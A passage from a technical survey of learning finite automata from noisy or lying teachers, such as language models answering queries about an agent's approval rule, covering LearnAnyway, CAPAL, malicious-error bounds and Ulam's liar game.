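| omissions, strict standard | m + ℓ + 1 | n(m + ℓ) | 9 and 160 |
| lies | order of m + nℓ | order of mn² + ℓn³ | 69 and 13,650 |

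In this example, three lies can require about 85 times as many membership queries as three omissions. Angluin and colleagues did not know whether a better algorithm could narrow the gap. For a formula with one term, the learner can handle omissions without equivalence queries, because every yes or no it receives is true. It needs at most nℓ + n + 1 membership queries (81 in the example) to meet the lenient standard.

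A similar shortcut would help with the approval rule, where violations are permanent. A version of LearnAnyway that used this fact could expose the lie about ras from the counterexample rass, whereas the general algorithm needs ras itself as a counterexample. The modified version would still learn nothing about ras from raas.

Bisht, Bshouty and Khoury answered the open questions from 1997 in *Learning with Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (2004; journal version 2008). They considered classes closed under projection, meaning that fixing the value of some features in a formula always yields another formula in the class. They proved that if such a class is learnable in polynomial time from honest membership and equivalence queries, it remains so when the membership answers contain malicious omissions or lies. One example is the class of formulas in which every feature appears at most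 once, a case Angluin and colleagues had listed as unsolved. The algorithm can also handle errors in the equivalence answers.

### Teachers who relate one trace to another

More recent work on omissions has made progress on learning automata from teachers whose answers about different traces are linked. Angluin and colleagues mention an early version of this idea from 1994, the "consistently ignorant" teacher, who must not say "don't know" when its other answers imply the answer. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) gives a learner for the teacher described earlier, who does not classify every trace but can state implications between the unclassified ones.

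Their learner keeps one observation table instead of splitting into copies, and leaves blanks where the teacher said "don't know". It passes the blanks to a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values satisfying a list of constraints. The constraints require the completed table to yield an automaton and to be consistent with every implication from the teacher. If the solver finds a solution, the learner proposes the resulting automaton. Otherwise, the solver identifies a small set of conflicting constraints, and the learner uses them to choose which rows to add to the table.

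If some acceptable target has n states, the learner needs to extend the table in this way at most n − 1 times. Each extension can multiply the number of kept traces by as much as k + 1, where k is the number of actions, so the table can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Exponential growth is most likely when the teacher rarely gives a definite answer.

Stan and colleagues tested the learner on 28 models of systems in which some configurations must never occur. The task was to find a set of configurations that includes the starting ones, excludes the bad ones, and cannot be left by any step of the system. Many such sets may exist, and any of them proves the system safe. With "don't know" answers and implications, the learner solved 23 of the 28 models. It solved 17 when the teacher had to say no instead of "don't know", and 18 when the teacher had to say yes. Always saying no in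 doubtful cases forces the learner towards the smallest acceptable set, which a finite automaton may be unable to describe even if it can easily describe a larger one. But on the 13 models that every version solved, always saying yes took fewer membership queries, 146 on average compared with 203.

These results are a reason to let a language model answer "unsure" instead of making it choose. They don't cover definite answers that are wrong, because the method assumes every definite answer and every implication is true. If a question is left open, such as whether late approval counts, the learner will use whichever answer the solver happens to pick, so someone should check that answer.

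### A fixed number of errors and a constant error rate

The guarantee for LearnAnyway is hard to apply to a language model because L is fixed, while a teacher with a constant error rate makes more errors the more it is asked. Over infinitely many traces it gives infinitely many wrong answers, so no finite L covers them all, and the specification its answers describe may not be expressible by any finite automaton.

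LearnAnyway makes matters worse because errors enlarge the distorted target, which then takes more queries to learn, and those queries produce more errors. A rough calculation for the rule with 20 states and 10 actions shows how low the error rate must be for the guarantee to apply. If the queried traces average ten steps, each error adds 11 to L. One run against a distorted target of 20 + L states can take about 11(20 + L)² queries, which at error rate η add about 121η(20 + L)² to L. The bound holds only if this amount does not exceed L, which is impossible unless η is below about one in 9,700. At that rate, a run of 4,500 queries, about the number needed when every answer is correct, would contain less than half an error on average. The worst-case guarantee therefore covers little more than the runs in which plain L* would probably have succeeded.

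Real runs need not be as bad as the worst case. In *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024) simulated a teacher whose membership answers are wrong with a fixed probability and stay wrong when the question is repeated, but whose counterexamples are always correct. They justify trusting the counterexamples by noting that engineers can often check a proposal against running software or a simulation. The target was a simple 20-state automaton that accepts a sequence if it contains more than three a's and more than two b's. The learner combined LearnAnyway with TTT, a relative of L* that asks fewer questions.

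As Chen and colleagues made the teacher return longer counterexamples, the number of errors rose steeply, and the learner needed tens of thousands of membership queries for this one small target. There are two plausible reasons. A long counterexample leads the learner to query more traces, and it is also unlikely to be a trace the teacher has already answered wrongly, so old errors stay hidden while new ones accumulate. In the approval example, a teacher that always preferred counterexamples of ten steps or more would return ras only after it ran out of longer ones.

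Chen and colleagues describe the growth as exponential and report that it continued even where the number of queries levelled off. This is odd, since at a constant error rate the number of errors should rise roughly in proportion to the number of queries. The growth itself is more convincing than the claim that it is exponential.

LearnAnyway did much better with short counterexamples. Chen and colleagues also used a language model as the teacher for automata from 28 textbook exercises, setting the counterexample length to 5 and allowing at most 50 membership queries per automaton. TTT alone recovered between 33% and 57% of the automata, depending on the prompt. With LearnAnyway, it recovered 83% for every prompt. The method can therefore help substantially with a teacher that the theorem does not cover, if the targets are small and the counterexamples short.

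Chen and colleagues' own variant recovered all of the automata. When a counterexample reveals a conflict that the learner cannot resolve, the variant builds a second automaton from the answers and counterexamples collected so far, and uses it to correct the stored membership answers in bulk. Exposing one wrong answer can therefore help correct others that no counterexample has revealed. The corrections are guesses, and Chen and colleagues prove no bound on how many queries the corrections will take. A wrong guess can delay the learner, but it can't make the final result wrong as long as the equivalence answers are correct.

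In a further simulation, they varied the error rate, using counterexamples of length 10. The number of counterexamples LearnAnyway needed grew exponentially with the error rate, while the number their variant needed stayed roughly stable. Above an error rate of 18%, learning from counterexamples alone and ignoring the membership answers was more efficient than either method. Methods designed for random errors at a constant rate can use much less reliable answers, but their results are only approximately correct.

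## Random errors that never correct themselves

LearnAnyway removes wrong answers one at a time, as counterexamples happen to expose them. The teacher never corrects a wrong answer, so repeating a question doesn't help. But if the errors are random, a learner can make most of them harmless without any counterexample by asking different questions that should have the same answer.

### Pooling answers about continuations

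L* already uses the fact that traces leading to the same state, such as the empty trace and ra, allow the same continuations, but it compares traces on very few suffixes. Its table had only two suffix columns when the wrong answer about ras moved ra from the clear state to the holding state.

With more suffixes, one lie no longer determines which state the learner assigns to a trace. There are 40 suffixes of up to three actions, counting the empty one, and the states clear and holding differ on 12 of them, all beginning with s. Suppose the learner asks about all 40 after the empty trace, after r and after ra, and the teacher again lies only about ras. The answers for ra then differ from those for the empty trace on two suffixes, and from those for r on 12. One lie causes two differences because ras comes up twice, as ra followed by s and as the empty trace followed by ras. A learner that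 matches ra with the closer row correctly puts it in clear, even though the false answer is still in the table.

### Approximate learning at any error rate below one half

Ron and Rubinfeld's 1995 algorithm learns automata approximately from membership queries with persistent errors, as they report in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (1997). It runs in polynomial time. The errors must be independent and equally likely on every trace, but their probability can be anything below 1/2. The teacher is like an endless list of traces marked yes or no, with a fixed share of the marks flipped at random. The algorithm uses the structure of the automaton to undo most of the flips. At an error rate of exactly 1/2, the marks contain no information about the automaton.

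Without equivalence answers, the result can only be approximate. Ron and Rubinfeld (1997) cite Angluin's 1981 argument about "combination-lock" automata, in which only one sequence of steps leads to the single accepting state. The earlier rule that allows exactly one trace of length 20 is a lock of this kind. With persistent errors at a rate of 10%, even querying the right trace among the million or so candidates does not identify it. The teacher will probably say yes to that trace, but it will also say yes to about 105,000 wrong ones of the same length, and repeating the queries will not distinguish them.

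Exact learning is possible without equivalence answers if the automaton has no such hidden states. Ron and Rubinfeld prove this for automata with a small cover time, meaning that a fairly short random walk from any state probably visits all the others. Their proof assumes fresh noise, though, which the learner can still average out. The approval rule doesn't meet the cover-time condition, because no walk ever leaves the violated state. If the learner can return to the start at any time, the noise-free version of the algorithm requires only that one initial random walk pass through every state.

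The 1995 guarantee also holds only under the uniform distribution, where all traces of a given length are equally likely. This distribution is a poor fit for the approval rule, because an agent that picks reading, getting approval and sending at random will soon send something it shouldn't. Only 7.7% of all 20-step traces obey the rule, and 0.13% of all 50-step traces. The specification "everything is forbidden" is therefore wrong on only about one in 800 of the 50-step traces, even though a monitor that used it would be useless.

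Even a learner not designed to handle random noise removes some of it. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) generated several hundred random automata and corrupted their answers in various ways. They ran an algorithm related to L*, replacing equivalence queries with large numbers of random membership queries. When they flipped a small share of the answers at random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the noisy teacher was. They had to limit the number of rounds because the learner would otherwise have kept adding states to fit the errors.

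Ye and colleagues also proved that if errors of this kind fall at random on infinitely many traces, then almost surely no computer program could list the traces that the noisy teacher allows. This helps to explain the result. A small automaton cannot reproduce such errors, so one that fits most of the answers will tend to resemble the original. The effect disappeared when a simple counting rule produced the errors.

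### Missing answers are easier to work around

Angluin and Slonim proved a stronger result for random omissions. In their model, each possible example independently has probability p of being one to which the teacher always answers "I don't know". The teacher always answers correctly on the other examples and on equivalence queries. The learner can exactly recover any monotone DNF formula, such as the earlier alert rule, for any p below 1.

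As in the algorithm for malicious errors, the learner strips features from a message that should raise an alert. It gets stuck when every smaller message it tries gets the answer "no" or "I don't know". Suppose it tries all messages with up to d fewer features and gets stuck more than d features away from every true term of the formula. Then at least 2^(d+1) − 2 of those messages should raise the alert, and the teacher must have failed on every one of them. That is at least two messages for d = 1 and at least six for d = 2.

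Angluin and Slonim add up the probability of such a failure over the whole descent and get at most p^(2^(d+1) − 2)/(1 − p). This is no more than 1/2 when d = 1 and p ≤ 0.5, or when d = 2 and p ≤ 0.72. Each descent therefore has at least an even chance of finding a new term, so a formula with m terms takes at most 2m descents on average. The learner adds every message that got "I don't know" to its formula as a possible term, and later counterexamples remove the wrong ones. With n features and half the answers missing, the expected number of queries is on the order of mn².

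Here, too, many questions bear on one fact, but a single yes is enough to settle it because every yes is true. The method therefore works even if the teacher fails on 90% of the examples. With a small change, it also works if the teacher's wrong answers are always "no", since every yes is still true. If the teacher can be wrong when it answers either yes or no, the learner can't trust any single answer and has to compare counts. Angluin and Slonim left that case open.

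The proof allows the equivalence teacher to choose counterexamples based on everything that has happened so far, but not on membership answers the learner hasn't yet requested. If it had access to those answers, it could locate the gaps and return messages for which all the smaller ones fall into gaps.

### Deriving the same-state test

Chen and colleagues define a probabilistic minimally adequate teacher (pMAT) as one that makes persistent errors on membership queries but answers equivalence queries perfectly. "Minimally adequate teacher" is Angluin's term for a teacher who answers both kinds of query. The 2024 version of the model uses a constant error rate, as their simulations do, while the 2026 version gives each complete prompt its own probability of a correct answer. The analysis of the algorithm, however, still assumes a single error rate η.

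That algorithm is CAPAL, short for Class-query Active, Persistent-noise-Aware Learning. It determines whether two traces u and v lead to the same state by comparing the teacher's membership answers on many suffixes. We assume that errors are independent across traces and occur at rate η.

Take a suffix e on which u and v truly agree, so that ue and ve have the same correct answer. The teacher's two answers differ only if exactly one of them is wrong. The probability of this is

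q = 2η(1 − η).

If u and v lead to the same state, q is the expected share of all suffixes on which the answers for u and v differ. Chen and colleagues call q the noise floor. At η = 0.1, q is 0.18.

Now take a suffix on which u and v truly differ. The teacher's answers differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 1 − q. If the two traces truly differ on a fraction d of the suffixes, the expected share of disagreements is

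(1 − d)q + d(1 − q) = q + d(1 − 2q) = q + d(1 − 2η)².

The last step holds because 1 − 2q = 1 − 4η + 4η² = (1 − 2η)². The observed difference between two different states therefore exceeds the noise floor by γ = d(1 − 2η)². Errors make this gap smaller than the true difference d, but it stays positive as long as η is below 1/2.

The learner can set its threshold halfway, at q + γ/2. It makes a mistake only if the observed share of disagreements on m suffixes strays from its expected value by γ/2 or more in the wrong direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−2m(γ/2)²) = exp(−mγ²/2). To bring it down to α, it is enough to take

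m ≥ 2 ln(1/α)/γ².

The table gives the number of suffixes for α = 0.05.

| Error rate η | States differ on half of suffixes | on 20% | on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37 | 229 | 3,653 |
| 0.1 | 59 | 366 | 5,852 |
| 0.2 | 185 | 1,156 | 18,493 |
| 0.4 | 14,979 | 93,617 | about 1.5 million |

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates how many suffixes the test needs. For η = 0.1 and states that differ on half of the suffixes, adding up binomial probabilities shows that 23 are enough. The pattern in the table holds with either calculation. The number of suffixes, m, grows with 1/d², so halving d quadruples it. Rules with rare exceptions therefore need the most suffixes. If there are three actions, and two states differ only on continuations that begin with one particular sequence of three steps, d is at most 1/27. At η = 0.1 the test then needs more than 10,000 suffixes, and each further step in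 the sequence multiplies that number by nine.

The approval rule needs fairly few membership answers by this measure, though still far more than with a perfect teacher. Of the 364 suffixes of up to five actions, clear and holding differ on 88, or 24%. At η = 0.1 the formula gives 251 suffixes, so a single comparison of r with ra can require about 500 membership answers, whereas L* learned the whole rule from 17 correct answers.

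A run contains many comparisons, and a 5% risk of error in each would soon add up. By the union bound again, setting α to 0.00005 keeps the total risk over 1,000 comparisons to 5%, but raises the number of suffixes from 59 to 194.

### How CAPAL builds an automaton

CAPAL follows the general plan of L*, including its table of traces and suffixes, but it can treat two traces as the same state even when their rows differ. The 2024 method of Chen and colleagues let wrong answers shape the automaton and then repaired the stored answers in bulk, whereas CAPAL is designed to prevent a single wrong answer from shaping it.

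The learner begins by estimating the teacher's error rate, η. The worked example in the 2026 paper uses a few dozen membership queries for this. The estimate is difficult because nobody has marked the teacher's answers as right or wrong. A disagreement rate of 18% between two traces points to an error rate of 10% if the traces lead to the same state, but the learner doesn't yet know which traces do. The proof by Chen and colleagues therefore uses a safe upper limit on η instead of the true value. A high limit makes the learner slower to declare two traces different.

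This safety margin can hide real differences between states. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the limit is 20%. The assumed noise floor is then 0.32 instead of 0.18. States that differ on fewer than 22% of the suffixes have an expected disagreement below 0.32, so more suffixes will not help the test tell them apart. The clear and holding states differ on 24%, which puts their expected disagreement only just above the floor.

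Once it has a noise floor, CAPAL compares the kept traces and merges those that pass the same-state test. Each comparison must use a small core set of suffixes and can draw additional evidence from a larger pool, up to a budget. The learner declares two traces different if their share of disagreements exceeds q + τ, where the tolerance τ is the smaller of a preset maximum and √(ln(2/α)/(2m)). It stores verdicts of "different" and reuses them as long as the suffixes and the threshold don't change. It does not store verdicts of "same", so later evidence can still separate the traces.

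The table must be closed and consistent in this looser sense. If a one-step extension fails the test against every kept trace, the learner keeps that extension and its prefixes. If two traces in the same group lead to different groups after the same action, the learner uses a discrimination tree to find a new suffix that distinguishes them.

Each branching point of this tree holds a suffix, and each leaf holds a group of traces. In the tree for the approval rule, the empty suffix at the top separates violated from the rest, and the suffix s below it separates clear from holding. The suffix at the point where two groups' branches split distinguishes those groups. For example, if the action a leads from one group to both clear and holding, the learner takes s from the tree and adds the column as. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 branching points, so the core stays small. If a wrong answer has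 made the suffix useless for the current traces, the learner tries other short suffixes.

CAPAL then builds an automaton with one state per group. A state accepts if most of the stored answers for its traces are yes, unless a counterexample has already shown whether it should accept.

When a proposal fails, the learner treats the counterexample's correct label as certain and replaces any stored answer for that trace. It then looks for a step at which the proposal makes a wrong transition, much as the improved version of L* does. If it finds one, it adds a suffix to the core and the counterexample's prefixes to the kept traces. If it doesn't, the transitions are probably right and the state has the wrong verdict, so the learner changes the verdict and asks nothing new. It adds all of the counterexample's suffixes only if the same counterexample comes back. Asking fewer questions limits the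 build-up of new errors that slowed LearnAnyway.

In the worked example, Chen and colleagues simulate a teacher with η = 0.1 for the rule that a trace must contain an even number of a's. The teacher permanently misjudges the one-step trace a. CAPAL's first proposal has the right two states and transitions, but both states accept. The equivalence teacher returns the trace a as a counterexample, the learner corrects the verdict, and the second proposal is right. The teacher also misjudges other traces, including aba, but the learner reaches the right answer without having to detect those errors.

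### What the theorems prove

Chen and colleagues prove that if CAPAL stops, its automaton is exactly right. They also prove that it does stop, with high probability, if η is below 1/2, the equivalence answers are perfect and the learner uses a safe limit on η. It then needs a number of equivalence queries of order n. The number of membership queries is of order

k·n²·ρ + n·L + m·k·n·ρ,

where k is the number of actions and L the length of the longest counterexample. The access diameter ρ is the number of steps it takes to reach the most distant state by the shortest route. The last term is the price of the same-state test. For the rule with 20 states and 10 actions, and with ρ = 5, that term is 59,000 if all states differ on half of the suffixes and about 5.9 million if some differ on only 5%, leaving constant factors aside.

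As with L*, the equivalence teacher's final acceptance guarantees that the result is correct. A learner that only guessed would have the same guarantee, and Angluin and Slonim note that a learner in their own model could simply propose one candidate after another. There are 157,464 ways to fill in an automaton with three states and three actions, so a guessing learner could eventually find the approval rule without a single membership query. For 20 states and 10 actions, the number of candidates has 267 digits. CAPAL's contribution is to shorten the search, and the quality of the membership answers affects only the search's length.

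The bound on the length of the search is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues treat m as a constant that depends on the noise and the desired confidence, but it also depends on γ. γ in turn depends on how different the target's states are, and that difference can shrink rapidly as targets grow. In the rule that allows one trace of length 20, the starting state and the state for traces that can no longer lead to the allowed one differ on exactly one suffix. No number of suffixes could separate these states by the share on which they disagree, so the learner has to rely on counterexamples.

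According to the proof, each counterexample makes progress because it either corrects a verdict or adds a suffix that separates two states. This argument seems to have a gap. In the proof, two states count as separated once a single core suffix distinguishes them, but the test uses the share of disagreements over all suffixes. Adding one suffix to 59 hardly changes that share. At η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, if the first 59 suffixes show no true difference, about 19 distinguishing suffixes are needed to raise the expected disagreement above the threshold. Fewer would be needed with a lower preset maximum for the tolerance. The limit on equivalence queries is therefore convincing for targets whose states differ on a fair share of suffixes, but doubtful for rules with rare exceptions.

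The preset maximum causes another problem. Hoeffding's inequality justifies a tolerance of √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), and the guarantee doesn't hold for a smaller one. In the worked example, the disagreement rates are multiples of 1/8 and later of 1/9, so the test used only eight or nine suffixes. For eight suffixes and α = 0.05, the tolerance should be 0.48 and the threshold 0.66, but the example uses a threshold of 0.3. With that threshold, two traces that lead to the same state have a 16% chance of looking different, over three times the 5% that the proof would allow. The run still succeeded, as most runs on such a small target would.

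The test also requires errors to be independent across traces, which the pMAT definition doesn't guarantee. Under that definition, repeated answers to one prompt are independent, but the relation between errors on different prompts is unspecified. Even if errors are independent, one wrong answer can count twice in a comparison, as the one about ras did. The learner can prevent this by using suffixes of equal length, because adding them to two different traces can never produce the same trace.

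Unequal error rates can also make the learner split a state incorrectly. Suppose a teacher answers wrongly on 5% of short traces and 25% of long ones, and the learner uses the average rate, 15%. It then predicts that two traces in the same state will disagree on 25.5% of suffixes. Two long traces in the same state will actually disagree on 37.5%, so with enough suffixes the learner will put them in different states.

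### Runs with simulated errors

Chen and colleagues tested CAPAL with simulated teachers that had error rates from 0 to 20% and gave counterexamples of up to ten steps. As the error rate rose, CAPAL needed fewer membership queries than LearnAnyway, and the number of counterexamples stayed stable. It learned the targets within 50,000 membership queries. With real language models as teachers, it recovered more automata than LearnAnyway for four of the five kinds of prompt.

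Above an error rate of about 18%, learning from counterexamples alone took fewer queries, the same crossover as for the 2024 method. Membership answers therefore stop being worth using well below the theorem's limit of 1/2. The formula for m is consistent with this, since the test needs 2.4 times as many suffixes at an error rate of 18% as at 10%, and 256 times as many at 40%.

*CEDAR* uses CAPAL to learn constraints for an agent in Minecraft, and people supplied counterexamples for three of them. "Sleep at night" took eight counterexamples and ended with nine states, "mining only at night" took five and ended with five, and "stay in the windswept forest" took four and ended with two. With perfect membership answers, L* needs at most n − 1 counterexamples for a target with n states, which would be eight, four and one here. The extra counterexamples for the last two constraints may have corrected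 the language model's answers or added actions that were missing from the learner's initial list, but three constraints are too few to tell.

The simulated teachers made their errors independently, so these runs tested CAPAL under the conditions Chen and colleagues designed it for. A language model that accepts late approval makes systematic errors, and its answers are fully consistent with one another. The same-state test only compares answers with each other, so it won't detect these errors.

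## Error patterns and error rates that no learner can overcome

CAPAL's same-state test can't detect a teacher that consistently misreads the rule, and no better test could. If two specifications are close enough, a teacher with few errors can give the same answers for both. A learner with only those answers can't tell which specification is the target.

### A teacher halfway between two rules

Suppose two specifications disagree on a fraction d of traces, and the teacher follows the first on half of those traces and the second on the other half. On all other traces, the specifications agree and the teacher answers correctly. The teacher is then wrong on a fraction d/2 of all traces, whichever specification is the target. Because its answers are the same in either case, the learner reaches the same result however many questions it asks, and that result can't be exactly right for both specifications.

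Under one misreading of the approval rule, an approval lasts forever, so an agent that has been approved once may send anything, even after it reads another confidential file. The misreading and the correct rule differ on eight of the 81 possible four-step traces.

| Traces | Approval rule | Permanent approval | Halfway teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| arsr, arsa, arss, rars | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
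| aars, sars, arrs, asrs | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

The halfway teacher makes four errors whichever rule is the target, an error rate of 4.9%. If a teacher made at most three errors on the eight traces, a learner that knew the target was one of these two rules could ask about all eight and go with the majority. Four errors split the answers evenly, so there is no majority.

With more than two candidates, the number of wrong answers needed to defeat a learner depends on the two candidates that are most alike. For finite automata, one wrong answer can be enough, as with the lie about ras. A learner that can't rely on counterexamples has to either rule out such similar candidates in advance, for instance by limiting the number of states, or accept an approximate result.

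The distance between two rules also depends on which traces we count. The approval rule and its misreading differ on 1 of 27 three-step traces, 41 of 243 five-step traces and about two thirds of 20-step traces. In an agent's ordinary work, they differ only when the agent has been approved once, reads another confidential file and then sends something without a new approval. If that happens in one trace in 500, a teacher that follows the misreading is right on 99.8% of traces.

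Such a teacher never contradicts itself, because it answers every query according to the same wrong rule. In the L* run from the first section, none of the 17 membership queries contains an approval, then a reading, then a sending that the two rules judge differently, so the teacher answers all 17 correctly and the learner proposes the approval rule. If the same teacher also answers the equivalence query, it rejects this correct proposal and returns ars as a trace that should be allowed. The learner then builds the four-state automaton for permanent approval, which the teacher accepts.

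### When the result can be no better than the teacher

The same problem arises in approximate learning. Any specification's distances from the two candidates add up to at least d, so the learner's result is at least d/2 from one of them. If that candidate is correct, the result is wrong on at least a fraction d/2 of the traces, which is the teacher's error rate. Without information about where the errors fall, a learner can't be guaranteed to be more accurate than its teacher.

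*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts random errors with errors placed by an adversary. When chance flips each label independently at any fixed rate below 1/2, many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy. But if an adversary places the errors, their rate is essentially a lower limit on the error of the result.

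A learner restricted to sensible rules may make more errors than its teacher. Given the halfway teacher's answers, a learner that picks one of the two rules is wrong on either none or all eight of the disputed traces. A learner that copies the answers is wrong on four whichever rule is correct, but it produces a specification that nobody would have written.

Sometimes there is no such compromise. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, considers a case where the whole disagreement lies in one example that comes up with probability 2η. An adversary with an error rate of η can then make the example's label look like a coin toss, and a learner that must answer yes or no risks an error of 2η. Blanc proves that a learner that may answer with a probability can reduce this to η if the adversary can change only labels. If the adversary can also change the examples, and the learner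 doesn't know their distribution, the best possible error is 1.5η. A monitor would have trouble using this improvement, because blocking half of the disputed sendings at random is a poor safety policy. A probability near 1/2 would be more useful as a reason to ask a person.

### Malicious examples

The classical bound for adversarial errors concerns a learner that receives examples instead of choosing its own queries. In Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, the learner requests an allowed or a forbidden example. With probability 1 − η it gets a genuine one, drawn from a fixed distribution, and with probability η it gets whatever an adversary who knows the target and the learner's internal state chooses. This adversary can replace the trace itself, which a teacher answering membership queries can't do. This setting fits a learner that asks a language model to write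 example traces.

Kearns and Li proved that if the result must be wrong on less than a fraction ε of the allowed examples and less than ε of the forbidden ones, η must be below ε/(1 + ε). Their proof again uses two targets that look alike. For example, one could be the approval rule and the other a prior-approval rule, under which approval counts only if it comes before the first reading. The first rule allows ras and forbids ars, and the second does the opposite. Both allow s and forbid rs.

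Suppose that under each rule, the genuine allowed examples are s with probability 1 − ε and the disputed trace with probability ε. The adversary always inserts the trace that only the other rule allows. The learner then receives these "allowed" examples:

| Example | Probability if the target is the approval rule | Probability if it is the prior-approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| s | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
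| ras | (1 − η)ε | η |
| ars | η | (1 − η)ε |

The two columns are equal when η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). The same construction works for the forbidden examples, with rs in place of s. At this rate, the learner receives the same data under both rules. To be accurate enough for the first rule, it must allow ras and forbid ars, and for the second it must do the reverse. If η is higher, the adversary can give genuine examples some of the times it could have cheated.

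The limit is 9.1% for ε = 10% and 0.99% for ε = 1%, no matter how much data or computing power the learner has. Kearns and Li give the rough rule that 90% accuracy requires fewer than about 10% errors.

Kearns and Li also remark that their results hold for learned rules that make random choices. That seems to be wrong for this bound, because a specification that allows ras and ars with probability 1/2 each has an error of only ε/2 under either target. Blanc has since shown that random choices halve the best achievable error in general, which raises the tolerable rate to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 16.7% for ε = 10%.

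The limits are much stricter for a learner that gets only allowed traces, such as logs of approved work. For a rule made of conditions joined by "and", with n possible features, Kearns and Li prove that η must be below ε/(n − 1). With 20 features and ε = 10%, that is about 0.5%. Even random misclassification at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) can make learning from allowed traces alone impossible if the learner is given only an upper limit on the error rate. With both allowed and forbidden traces, it could tolerate random misclassification at a rate of nearly 1/2.

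In this model, chance decides which examples the adversary may corrupt. In the "nasty" model, the adversary sees all the examples and then picks which to corrupt, which is closer to a language model, whose errors depend on the trace. Blanc and colleagues proved that the difference hardly matters for efficient algorithms that must work under every distribution, but it can matter a great deal if the distribution is fixed. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any factor r, there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately at some rate of malicious errors, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on that class when the adversary picks which examples to corrupt, at a rate r times lower.

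### Twenty questions with a liar

A learner that chooses its own questions has more power. In Ulam's puzzle, the person answering may lie once. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, let them lie in a fraction r of q answers, and require the questioner to identify one of N objects with certainty. Any yes-or-no question is permitted. Below a threshold, a number of questions proportional to log N is enough. Above it, the questioner can't always win, however many questions it asks. The threshold depends on the rules of play:

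- It is 1/2 if the share of lies may not exceed r at any point in the game.
- It is 1/3 if only the total number of lies is limited, so the liar can save them up.
- It is 1/4 if the liar also sees all the questions before answering any.

The threshold of 1/4 follows from the half-distance argument. Each object has its own sequence of q true answers, and a liar can hide the difference between two objects by lying on half of the questions that separate them. A single question separates at most N²/4 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of objects, which is slightly more than half. So some pair is separated by at most slightly more than half of the questions, and a liar can hide the difference between those two objects by lying on about a quarter of all q questions. With 1,000 objects, the figure is 25.03%.

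If the liar has to answer each question as it arrives, the questioner can adapt, and the threshold rises to 1/3. To see why it rises no further, suppose there are 30 questions, ten lies and three objects. The liar always gives an answer that is true for at least two of the objects, so each answer counts as a lie against at most one. Once an object has ten lies against it, the liar ignores it and divides any further lies between the other two. Over the 30 questions, that leaves at most 20 lies against those two, so the liar can keep each at ten or fewer, and both remain possible at the end.

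Limiting the fraction of lies at every point prevents the liar from saving up too many of them. Suppose the limit is 25% and the first 90 answers were honest. The liar can now lie 30 times in a row, but if the questioner asks the same question 91 times, most of those 91 answers must be true.

Learning from a language model differs from this game in two ways. The liar can lie only a limited number of times, so the questioner can get past the lies by repeating questions, whereas a model with a persistent error can give the same wrong answer a thousand times. The questioner may also ask about any set of objects, while a membership query concerns one trace. *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) shows how much restricting the questions can limit the questioner. If the object is a number and the questioner may ask only about single binary digits, the liar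 can use all its lies on one digit. With 10% lies and questions asked one at a time, the questioner can then never identify a number from more than 512 possibilities. With unrestricted questions, there is no upper limit on the number of possibilities at that rate.

The rates in the table below therefore can't be compared without their assumptions.

| Errors | Tolerable rate | What the learner achieves |
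|---|---|---|
| random and fresh | below 1/2 | corrected membership answers, with high probability |
| random and persistent | below 1/2 | an approximately correct automaton, for uniformly random traces |
| lies limited at every point | below 1/2 | certain identification, with any yes-or-no questions |
| lies limited in total | below 1/3 | the same |
| lies limited in total, all questions known in advance | below 1/4 | the same |
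| malicious examples | below ε/(1 + ε), or 9.1% for ε = 10% | a definite rule with error below ε |
| wrong answers on any chosen traces | below d/2, or 4.9% for the two approval rules on four-step traces | the right choice between two rules at distance d |

### Random and structured errors in practice

Ye and colleagues tested how an ordinary learner copes with different kinds of errors. They generated random automata with roughly 20 to 60 states and 3 to 20 actions, and random traces with an average length of 99. All errors were persistent. The learner was the relative of L* described earlier, and it stopped after at most 250 rounds.

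In one experiment, the teacher's answers were flipped at random, and in another, its errors followed a counting rule. Under this rule, each action had a fixed whole-number weight, and the teacher wrongly allowed every forbidden trace whose weights, plus a starting value, added up to zero or less. The table gives average error rates for 50 automata with random flips and about 160 with the counting rule.

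| Kind of error | Teacher wrong on | Learned automaton wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| random | 1% | 12.6% |
| random | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| random | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| random | 0.15% | 0.027% |
| random | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| counting rule | 1.24% | 2.59% |
| counting rule | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| counting rule | 0.14% | 0.21% |
| counting rule | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| counting rule | 0.025% | 0.035% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the learner removed almost all the random errors. It never removed the counting errors, even when the teacher was wrong on only one trace in 4,000. The learned automaton was always closer, on average, to the faulty teacher than to the original, but it wasn't a faithful copy of the teacher because a finite automaton can't count without limit.

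The algorithm behaves well with random noise, as Ye and colleagues conclude, but only at rates below about 0.25%. At 1%, the learned automaton was wrong about 13 times as often as its teacher, and random errors did more damage than the counting rule did at a similar rate. The learner was probably building states to fit individual wrong answers. In a follow-up with 60 automata, the learned automata averaged 183 states at 1% noise and 67 at 0.1%.

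These two failures have different remedies. A better learner, such as CAPAL, can tolerate a random error rate far above 1%, because random errors follow no pattern and average out over many answers. When errors follow a rule, more answers only make that rule clearer. To choose the original target over the version that includes the errors, the learner would need other information, such as a limit on the target's size.

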